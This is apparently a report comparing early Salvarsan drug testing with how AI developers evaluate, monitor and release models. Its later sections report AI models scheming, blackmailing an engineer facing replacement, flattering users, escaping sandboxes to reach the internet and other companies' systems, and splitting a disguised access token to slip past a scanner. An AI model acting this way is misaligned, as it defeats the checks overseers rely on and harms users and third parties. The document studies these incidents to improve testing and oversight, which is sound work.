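The doctors were still working out the dose. Schreiber and Hoppe began with 0.3 to 0.4 grams, saw relapses, and moved up to 0.6 or 0.7. They thought they could go higher, because animals tolerated considerably more. By January 1911, *Dioxydiamidoarsenobenzol* was calling 22 grains, about 1.4 grams, safe for an adult. It was sensible to raise the dose after relapses and use animal experiments as a guide to the upper limit, but this relied on people tolerating the drug as well as animals did. McDonagh came to believe that people were more sensitive.

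The method of injection also changed. Alt's original injection into muscle was large, strongly alkaline and extremely painful, and one patient died of shock. Some of the arsenic could remain in the muscle for 30 days. Schreiber and Hoppe instead injected 30 patients through a vein and saw no unpleasant effects, and Ehrlich later recommended this method.

### Missing comparisons and short follow-up

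In June 1910 Wechselmann told the Berlin Medical Society that a new drug raised three questions: whether it worked better on syphilis than existing drugs, whether it cured the disease, and whether its risks were in proportion to its benefits. In the published lecture, *Über die Behandlung der Syphilis mit Dioxydiamido-arseno-benzol* (1910), he was certain only about the first.

His comparison with mercury rested on individual patients. Ida H., a 20-year-old woman, had a dense rash of a kind that usually responded badly to treatment. She received 0.3 grams of 606 on 19 April, was clearly improving three days later, and had only faint marks after three weeks. Another patient with the same signs had used mercury ointment for five weeks with almost no change, then improved within eight days of an injection of 606. The comparison is suggestive, but doctors can easily find a patient whom the old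 treatment has failed, and such a patient makes any new treatment look good.

None of the early reports included a control group, meaning similar patients whom the same doctors treated differently over the same period. A later comparison that the James Lind Library reproduces shows how the doctors might have formed one. The patients had progressive paralysis, which doctors were by then treating with deliberate malaria infection because the fever helped. The doctor running the comparison gave malaria alone to 32 patients and malaria followed by Salvarsan to 33, alternating in order of admission. Alternation makes it harder to save the new drug for the patients most likely to recover, although a doctor who knows which treatment comes next can still depart from the order.

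A control group would have added little to the evidence on healing. Sores that took a month or more to clear under mercury disappeared in less than a week under 606, according to *Dioxydiamidoarsenobenzol*, and luck or the choice of patients can't easily explain so large a difference. The lack of controls mattered much more for judging lasting cures and rare harms, because syphilitic sores can heal on their own while the infection continues, and some patients who died after an injection had already been close to death.

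The short follow-up was at least as serious a weakness. Wechselmann had seen no relapses, but he had followed his longest-observed patients, two children, for only about three months, and he acknowledged that this was too short. Moberg wanted years of observation. *Salvarsan, or “606,” in the Treatment of Syphilis, with Report of Cases* describes a patient whose patches had disappeared by 31 January and whose blood test was negative on 2 February. On 1 March a new sore appeared on his ear, and he needed mercury. A doctor who stopped watching in mid-February would have counted him as cured. The article covers 54 private patients its author had managed to keep in touch with, so its relapse rate could be too high or too low, depending on which patients lost touch.

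By the end of 1910, Ehrlich's institute had sent 65,000 doses to 500 physicians, who treated more than 20,000 patients, over fifty times as many as in the reports Moberg had reviewed a few months earlier. The American physician Ballenger (1910), in *A Review of the Reports on the Use Ehrlichs New Remedy*, wrote that October that it was too early to do more than guess whether the cures would last. Five months later, after visiting the German clinics, Ballenger (1911), in *Salvarsan, or “606,” Ehrlich’s New Remedy for Syphilis*, declared that no scientific observation had ever been so thoroughly tested before general use. This may well have been true of the number of patients, but following them for only a few months couldn't show whether they would still be cured after five years.

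### Deaths and their denominators

*Dioxydiamidoarsenobenzol* counted twelve recorded deaths after injections up to January 1911. For 20,000 patients, that is about one death in 1,700. The figure is rough because it leaves out any deaths doctors didn't report and includes some patients who were dying anyway.

Better figures were slow to appear. In July 1919 a British minister told Parliament that there was no precise information on how many people in England and Wales had died after taking these drugs since the war began (Hansard, 1919). A special committee was investigating several deaths in military hospitals. Two years later the health minister, Sir Alfred Mond, put the risk at about one death per 4,300 patients, or one per 30,000 injections (*Parliament and the Professions*, 1921). Treatment centres had reported 21 deaths, but the drug had not caused three of them, and its part in five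 others was doubtful.

In *Ueber die Pathogenese der Salvarsantodesfälle der Schwangeren*, Wechselmann (1917) reported an even better record, with one death in almost seven years at 12,000 to 15,000 injections a year. The patient who died had been receiving a combined treatment.

| Period and place | Deaths | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All early users, to January 1911 | 12 recorded | About 1 in 1,700 patients |
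| Wechselmann's department in Berlin, about 1910 to 1917 | 1 | About 1 in 80,000 to 105,000 injections |
| British treatment centres, reported in 1921 | 21 reported, 13 to 18 of them possibly caused by the drug | About 1 in 4,300 patients, or 1 in 30,000 injections |

Wechselmann may have been more skilful than the average British doctor, but a single death among his patients doesn't prove it. At the British rate, 90,000 injections would cause three deaths on average, but a department would see one or none about one time in five. The fall between 1911 and 1921 is also hard to interpret. Doctors had learned to choose patients and doses better, but the two counts covered different patients and were made under different rules.

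The risk was too small for the first trials to measure. At one death per 4,300 patients, there was a 92% chance of seeing no deaths among 380 patients. Doctors would have needed nearly 13,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one. The mass distribution of late 1910 was therefore the first stage large enough to reveal the danger, but it could do so only if the 500 physicians reported patient deaths to someone who added them up.

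A fair judgement also needs the death rates for mercury and for untreated syphilis, but doctors mostly made these comparisons without figures. A medical journal's *Editorial* from a few years after the drug went on sale argued that one of mercury's greatest dangers was that it left syphilis uncured. The Danish figures, which attribute about 0.2% of all deaths to syphilis, allow a very rough estimate of how often the disease killed. If between 5% and 10% of Danes caught it, a guess based on the English figures, then syphilis killed between one in 50 and one in 25 of those infected, mostly despite the treatments of the day. That is roughly a hundred times the British death rate from the drug. The true gap could be larger, since doctors often recorded deaths from late syphilis under other causes. But the gap favours 606 only if the drug prevented those late deaths, and in 1910 nobody had followed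 patients long enough to know.

### Who was in danger

The deaths were hard to predict. Ehrlich had reasonably advised against giving 606 to people with hardened arteries, brain disease, kidney inflammation or damaged heart muscle. Wechselmann reported in 1917 that such patients could take the drug if doctors were careful, but that it sometimes poisoned people who seemed healthy. Death could follow the first injection or a later one. Sometimes several patients received the same solution at the same time and only one fell ill, so Wechselmann looked for the cause in the patient.

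He thought that pregnant women were in particular danger. In one list of deaths he accepted eight women as victims of Salvarsan, and five of them were pregnant. In a larger list, which may include some of the same cases, five out of 14 were pregnant. Another doctor, von Zumbusch, denied that pregnant women with healthy kidneys were at greater risk. Nobody could settle the point without knowing what share of the women who took Salvarsan were pregnant. If the share was one in ten, chance would produce five or more pregnant women among 14 deaths about 1% of the time, and if it was one in four, about 25% of the time.

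The case of one of the pregnant women, a 25-year-old waitress, raises a problem for the idea of a tolerated dose. In April 1912 she received 1.2 grams, an unusually large dose, and had only a fever and a brief rash. Seven weeks later she received half as much and died within three days. Wechselmann argued that this could not be ordinary arsenic poisoning, because a person who survives a large dose of arsenic doesn't later die from half that dose. He suspected that her kidneys or her metabolism had changed during those weeks. If so, a patient's tolerated dose can fall between one injection and the next, and a single measurement can't detect the change.

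Other doctors did see arsenic poisoning. Bingel (1914), in *Erwiderung auf die obenstehende Bemerkung des Herrn Prof. Neisser*, insisted that a patient in his department had died of it after Salvarsan injections. The symptoms and autopsy findings were typical, and the organs contained plenty of arsenic. The patient did not have syphilis, so the disease could not explain the death. Bingel and Wechselmann could both be right about their own cases. Some of the other injuries came from impure water or spoiled drug rather than anything particular to the patient.

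Wechselmann's concern carries extra weight because he had been one of the drug's leading supporters. In *On the Pathogenesis of Salvarsan Fatalities* (1913), the English edition of his book, he described the sudden deaths after injections into a vein as the blackest of the clouds over the treatment, and he had no doubt that Salvarsan was responsible.

### Nerve relapses and the single dose

Some patients developed trouble with their sight or hearing weeks or months after an injection. The main question was whether the drug or the disease had caused it. Doctors called these episodes nerve relapses, which implied that the disease was the cause. After atoxyl and arsacetin, it was natural to suspect the drug.

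The German doctor Schanz took the opposite view in a 1911 article, which Likhnitsky summarised in Russian. He described two patients with failing sight, an inflamed optic nerve and other signs of syphilis. Both improved within days of receiving Salvarsan, and their sight eventually returned to normal. He concluded that the nerve trouble other doctors had seen after Salvarsan was ordinary relapsing syphilis. *Dioxydiamidoarsenobenzol* mentions a similar case in which the inflammation began some weeks after the injection and cleared up with mercury treatment.

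Recovery under treatment for syphilis is good evidence that syphilis caused those particular cases, but it doesn't show that Salvarsan never harmed a nerve. Schanz's patients had lost some of their sight before they received the drug, so their cases couldn't show what it does to healthy eyes. Doctors could have learned more by comparing how often nerve trouble developed in patients on Salvarsan and in similar patients on mercury. Even if syphilis caused all the nerve trouble, the relapses were a failure of the treatment, because some microbes had survived it.

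Hata's rabbit tests were a good guide to how fast a sore would heal, but not to how many doses a person would need. Ehrlich had hoped for a cure with one injection. Salvarsan apparently cured many patients that way, but it only partly helped others and did nothing for some, and many relapsed. Some German doctors therefore followed it with mercury. By 1921, according to Mond's figures, British patients were receiving about seven injections each.

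The public had heard about the single injection. *The Danger of Salvarsan* (1911), an American editorial, complained that newspapers had raised enormous hopes. It also complained that doctors had used the drug "with lavish hand" in almost every phase of the disease since it went on sale in the United States that January. Its readers already knew that patients had died or suffered serious eye trouble.

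### Neosalvarsan

Ehrlich's laboratory kept working after Salvarsan went on sale, and Neosalvarsan, number 914, followed in 1912. The chemists made it by treating Salvarsan with a sodium compound that made it dissolve more easily. This was important because a doctor giving Salvarsan had to dissolve the powder, neutralise it with an exact amount of caustic soda, filter it and dilute it to about 300 millilitres, all with as little exposure to air as possible. Neosalvarsan was also easier to manufacture. According to Travis, it became the most widely used drug for syphilis and remained in use until the 1940s.

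A dose ratio would not have shown most of these advantages. The laboratory had ranked compounds based on injections that skilled staff gave to animals, and preparing injections became a serious problem only when thousands of doctors had to do it in ordinary surgeries. Rare deaths still occurred with neosalvarsan. One of the pregnant women on Wechselmann's list tolerated 0.75 grams of it and died after receiving 1 gram five days later.

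Sources differ on whether it was stronger than Salvarsan. The James Lind Library says that it "appeared more active", but Wechselmann gave it in much larger doses, at one time 1.5 grams twice a week, compared with 0.3 to 0.45 grams of a sodium form of Salvarsan three times a week.

Gram for gram, neosalvarsan was weaker than salvarsan, partly because it contains less arsenic, but it had the better ratio of tolerated dose to effective dose in the animal tests by Raiziss and colleagues. On their figures, a doctor who gave each drug at the same fraction of its tolerated dose would have found neosalvarsan about one and a half times as effective.

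## How AI developers compare candidate models before release

Premise 1, that a stand-in test predicts what matters in use, was true of Salvarsan for some outcomes, such as the healing of sores, but not for others, such as rare deaths. Similarly, AI developers' tests are fairly good at catching common faults that someone thought to look for, but much worse at catching other faults.

### From checkpoint to public release

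In late 2026, developers of leading models typically run automated tests on a model's checkpoints, have experts probe it, have their own staff use it, give it a limited release, and then release it fully and monitor it. The stages overlap, and the details differ between companies.

Automated tests are the cheapest way to compare candidate models. A program gives each model a large set of prompts or tasks, and another program, often an AI model itself, scores the results. Developers publish many of the scores in a system card, a document released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes scores from a set of conversations modelled on real ones. OpenAI chose this set because its existing models handled the conversations badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The scores can show that Astra did better than the previous model, but not how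 often an ordinary user will receive a harmful answer.

The scores can also be wrong. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly.

In red teaming, experts try to make the model misbehave. Google (2026) describes its testing as a combination of large-scale automated tests and red teaming. Other AI models now do some of this work. OpenAI's attacker models could read Astra's answers and change their approach during the conversation. OpenAI kept some of these attackers out of Astra's training to check whether Astra had learned to resist attacks in general or only those used in its training.

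Astra had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend, before OpenAI's staff could use it. After a restricted period, staff could use it more widely as a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs on its own.

The limited release can be very short. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations received the model on the first day and paying ChatGPT users received it over the following days. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, as Mills (2026) reported on 30 September in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Google announced its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and made it generally available thirteen days later, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Ehrlich's chosen doctors,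 by contrast, had exclusive use of 606 for months. A few days are enough to find a fault that turns up in most conversations, but not one that develops over weeks of use, such as a user coming to depend on the model.

After release, AI developers have a big advantage over Ehrlich. He depended on 500 physicians to report what happened to their patients. OpenAI runs Astra on computers it controls, and it monitors for signs of misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have the model operate tools. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts. Monitoring still finds only what the monitor can recognise, and only after the model has acted.

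### What staff use revealed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) illustrates why the staff stage exists. In the first half of 2026, a limited number of OpenAI's staff began using an unreleased model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The model soon did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

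In one case, while working on a problem that other systems had already solved, the model tried to get their private solutions. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised both halves and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never saw the whole token. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can easily miss this, because each step may look acceptable by itself.

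OpenAI withdrew the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

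OpenAI also reports that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it went on to behave more safely in use. This directly supports premise 1, though OpenAI gives no figures. The support covers only failures that have already happened, because each test requires a real incident to copy.

### How many candidates the developers report

Developers' safety documents mostly describe the model they released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release. It does not give the number of Astra checkpoints OpenAI tested or describe any that OpenAI rejected. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both of which OpenAI released.

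Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also covers two variants, but they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's extra safeguards stop it from doing certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. For the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the alignment results for Mythos and inferred that Fable's alignment would be similar because the underlying model was the same. Google's Argon report is organised by type of risk, with chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that xAI ran all the reported tests on a near-final checkpoint.

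The published counts of one or two include only the versions that the companies tested for release or released. Each company could have tried and dropped far more.

Comparing a new model only with the one it replaces shows customers whether the new one is an improvement, but not whether the company picked the best of its candidates or how much luck helped the winner. Similarly, comparing 606 with mercury but not with the other arsenic compounds would not show whether Hata chose the best compound.

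Companies sometimes mention a model they held back. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back several, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the most detailed public account of a bad candidate is probably still one that Anthropic published in May 2025.

### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

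In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic is unusually frank about earlier versions of the model. It had given an early snapshot to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived more than any other leading model it had studied. In some runs the snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to release the snapshot publicly or internally.

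Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests, and attributed it to early versions following harmful standing instructions far too readily. They would even help plan a terrorist attack if the instructions called for it. This was partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to teach the model to resist such instructions. Benda's unused sample had also been misplaced through an oversight. Anthropic restored the missing examples, continued training, and reported that the problem had largely gone.

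Comparing versions succeeded here, and the process was more like Bertheim's chemistry than like picking the best of a batch. The testers found a particular fault, and the developer traced it to a likely cause, changed the training and checked again. Anthropic was also training the model in other ways during this period, so the restored examples may not account for all of the improvement.

The testing of the final model was less convincing than the earlier testing of the snapshot. Apollo's advice was about the snapshot. For the final model, Anthropic relied on its own tests and concluded that the model behaved roughly like others already on the market. If Apollo had repeated its original tests on the final version, with the same prompts and scoring, anyone could have compared the two results directly.

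Apollo's tests were also harsher than ordinary use. Many of the prompts told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, which few customers would write. A high rate of deception under such prompts is therefore a poor estimate of how often customers would encounter deception, but it is much better evidence of how two models compare if both get the same prompts.

Removing this fault did not make the model harmless. In one test with a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic published this figure and released the model with stricter security than it had used for earlier ones. A developer may release a model with a known fault if it judges the fault tolerable.

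### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A month before Claude Opus 4 came out, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that its tests had not screened out. OpenAI described the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April 2025 and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began sending out an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

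OpenAI had several signals before the launch:

| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial in which a small number of users received the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none among its launch tests |

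The experts' doubts were vague. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and none formally reported sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI trusted two sets of good numbers over the experts' impressions, mainly because the trial users were happy, and later called this the wrong decision.

More trial users would not have helped. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model will score better in a trial that measures whether they like it, and a larger trial will only make that result more certain. Early doctors missed the deaths after Salvarsan because they were rare, whereas the flattery was common enough for the public to notice within a weekend.

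OpenAI's training had pushed in the same direction. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing drugs one at a time in Ehrlich's laboratory had the opposite weakness, because it could miss two that worked well only together.

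In Ehrlich's work, the closest parallel to the expert testers' unease is the circling of the mice that arsacetin had cured. The testers' unease turned out to be the best evidence available, even though it wasn't a measurement.

OpenAI changed its procedure afterwards. It said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only a matter of judgement and the other numbers looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. The sycophancy tests will catch another flattering model, and letting judgement block a launch could also help with faults nobody has identified yet.

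### Why there is no dose ratio for a model

Ehrlich could rank compounds by a single figure because both halves of it were doses of the same substance, so the units cancelled.

A language model has no dose in this sense. No one can raise a single quantity until the model becomes useful, raise it further until the model becomes harmful, and compare the two levels. The same model, at the same setting, may help one person write a letter and another break into a computer. The developer can limit what the model will do or who may use it, as with Fable's extra safeguards.

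Usefulness and harm also come in many kinds. OpenAI's card for Astra has separate chapters on, among other things, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), health, false statements, alignment and how easily people can monitor the model. One model can be better than another on most of these and worse on the rest. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks and at staying within the limits of its task. But it was harder to monitor, because it was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. It could also sometimes evade monitoring when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, which may well have been right, but a single ratio of usefulness to harm could not have settled the decision.

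According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI gave the two GPT-6.2 models the same ratings for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks, but only Astra reached the "High" level for the ability to improve AI systems.

A developer could still invent a ratio, such as tasks completed per leak of private data. Suppose variant A completes 80% of its tasks and leaks once in 1,000 tasks, while variant B completes 70% and leaks once in 2,000. A completes 800 tasks per leak and B completes 1,400, so B looks better. But if A refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon and B refuses 97%, the ranking depends on how many leaks are as bad as one act of help with a weapon, which neither test measures. With dozens of measures, a developer could justify almost any ranking by choosing the weights.

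Choosing between two candidates is easy only when one is at least as good as the other on every measure and better on at least one, which economists call a Pareto improvement. OpenAI claims a Pareto improvement for Astra on only two measures, because it handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones. That result is useful because a model can look very safe just by refusing everything.

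One advantage of having a long list of separate scores instead of a ratio is that the list can show odd behaviour that a single figure can hide.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Rare harms are hard to measure, even for a developer who cares about only one kind. Under a rule that *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* borrows from medicine, a candidate that completes 3,000 independent trials without a severe failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

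A failure rate of one in 1,000 is far too high for many kinds of harm. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 severe failures daily. The true rate could also be zero, and the trials can't distinguish between the two.

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 in 34 | About 29,500 |
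| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 54,000 | About 1 in 18,000 | About 55 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 |

A score of 0% means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI tested whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Luck can't explain a difference that large over any reasonable number of attempts. But if Astra made 100 attempts, its true rate could still be almost 3%.

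The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A developer may reach 3,000 trials by running 300 prompts ten times each. If a given prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the repeats add no information, and the limit is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The trials also have to resemble real use, because the limit applies only to the kind of prompts tested.

Choosing between two candidates takes many more trials than checking one. If one variant fails once in 1,000 uses and another once in 2,000, a developer needs about 47,000 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Ehrlich would have needed a similar number of patients to choose between two drugs by their death rates, if those rates were this low.

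AI developers can compare models on tens of thousands of tasks before release, which is a great advantage over medicine. No doctor in 1910 could have tried two drugs on that many patients before deciding which to sell. In a simulation that used more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as Sol did. However, a flag is not a confirmed harm, and OpenAI's engineers may use a model quite differently from the public.

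A low average failure rate can be misleading when someone is trying to cause harm. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as a web page. On one set of these attacks, the share that OpenAI's models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.21% chance of success, still has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its jailbreak tests, which a model passes only if it resists every attack in a series.

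Red teamers, who deliberately search for failures, find rare ones much sooner than random trials would. But their results don't measure how often ordinary users will encounter a failure that an expert found after a week of trying.

### Harm before release

A modern AI model can act on the world while people are still testing it, so it may do harm before the testing is finished. The discussion so far has assumed that testing comes first, which was nearly true for Ehrlich. A new compound could hurt nobody until someone took it or handled it carelessly, and the first tests were on mice.

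A developer can't always undo what a model does in a test, as OpenAI found with the unreleased model that got around the scanner. During an internal test, OpenAI asked it to improve the training of a small language model, a task from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, and to post the results only on the company's Slack. The contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted on GitHub. The post did no obvious damage and OpenAI quickly took it down, but several contestants had already seen it, and later record-setting entries built on the idea.

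A worse incident followed in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models broke out of their isolation during internal tests of their hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. This was reasonable, but it made the tests more dangerous than ordinary use would have been.

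In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Astra came out on 3 September. On 20 September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and this time also testing, until 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. EconoTimes also reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments.

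OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outside users. As EconoTimes summarises it, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next:

- During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of the sandbox. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work.
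- Before staff can use a model with the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, studies the alerts from staff use, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

A central system can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though a model can issue many commands in that time. If the system goes down, the output of the most capable research models stops automatically. OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to escape.

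OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Astra was the first model to reach that level, for cyberattacks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly calls for checks on dangerous abilities throughout a model's life. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

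These measures change the order of testing that Ehrlich's example suggests. His laboratory could make a compound first and then find out how dangerous it was. A developer whose models may break out during a test needs a sandbox it has good reason to trust, and some evidence about the models' behaviour, before it runs the test meant to supply that evidence. Early checkpoints help because they are usually less capable than later ones, so testing them is less risky. The developer then has to use the results to predict how a more capable checkpoint will behave, so these early tests are also stand-in tests.

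## Why the best score among many candidates misleads

Premise 2 of the argument from Ehrlich's precedent is that choosing the highest scorer among many candidates yields a better candidate. This is true on average if the candidates really differ and the test measures something relevant. But the winner is usually worse than its score suggests, and the gap tends to grow with the number of candidates.

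### Quality, luck and the winner's score

A test score is a candidate's true quality plus some error. The error depends on which questions the testers happened to ask in a prompt test, or on how hardy the animals were in an animal test. Picking the top scorer leads to selection bias because its error tends to have raised its score.

Suppose 27 model variants are equally good, and the error in each score has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) of *s*. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best score will be about 2.0*s* too high on average, or 10 points if *s* is 5 points. The best of two is about 0.56*s* too high, the best of ten 1.5*s*, and the best of 600 3.1*s*. The error in the best score grows slowly because a new candidate raises that score only if it exceeds one that is already high.

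Usually the candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Call the variance (the squared standard deviation) of true quality *V* and the variance of the error *E*. On average, a fraction *V* / (*V* + *E*) of the winner's lead over the other candidates' average is real. If the two variances are equal, about half the lead disappears on a retest. A winner that scored 1,240 when the others averaged 1,200 should score about 1,220 the next time. It was still worth choosing, since it is probably 20 points better than a variant picked at random.

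Repeating a test doesn't correct flaws in the test itself. The people who liked OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in its trial would probably have liked it again in another. A score can include a bonus for qualities that don't help in real use, and choosing the top scorer selects for this bonus as well as for luck. If quality, bonus and luck all vary equally and independently, only a third of the winner's lead will survive in real use, on average. A retest using the same method would still show two-thirds of the lead, because the bonus would count again.

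### Meta's 27 private variants

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which one AI model's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Ignoring ties, a model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of the time.

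*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies privately tested many variants under code names and published the score of only one. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

Singh and colleagues counted the private variants by collecting 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and could not identify the makers of another 14. The method is approximate because a model's answer can be wrong. The researchers place all 27 of Meta's variants in March, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, although their own records list two in February. Meta had another 16 variants on a separate leaderboard for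 models that work with images.

The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that one model then appeared publicly in second place. The Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was also a version that Meta had customised to please human voters, according to an Arena statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025).

Singh and colleagues prove that the best of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than a single one. The top score falls below a given level only if every score does. If one score has a probability *F* of falling below that level, then *N* independent scores all do so with probability *F*ᴺ, which is smaller than *F* unless *F* is 0 or 1. For example, if each of 27 equally good variants has a 90% chance of scoring below 1,220, the chance that all 27 do is about 6%.

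The effect shrinks as the number of votes grows. By the paper's formula, the standard deviation of the error in an Arena score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6.3 points at 3,000. The table shows how much the best score will overstate a variant's quality if all the variants are equally good.

| Equal variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
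|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

The main simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a larger effect because it assumes that the variants differ in quality. Testing 20 variants puts the best score about 50 points above the average of 1,200. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only ten variants, which is inconsistent with this result.) A 50-point lead would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, random voting error would account for only about 3 points of that lead.

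So the 50 points are mostly a real gain, at least in what voters prefer, but they still make the leaderboard a poor way to compare companies. In another of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its maker tests several variants while the rival submits only one.

The researchers also tried this on the real site, by submitting models of their own:

| Models submitted | Scores | Other models ranked between them |
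|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1,052 and 1,069 | 4 |
| Two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,059 and 1,097 | 9 |

Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 25 points, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four, and the first result is unremarkable. Luck would produce a 38-point gap only about 3% of the time, so the two variants of the larger model probably differed, although Cohere's internal tests had rated both as strong finalists. Two pairs are too few to show how much a company typically gains from private testing, but they show how easily a model can move several places.

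Testing more variants also brings a company more data. When the researchers went from one variant to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%, and a company can use that data to train its models to score well on the test. Google and OpenAI had each already received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received about 30%.

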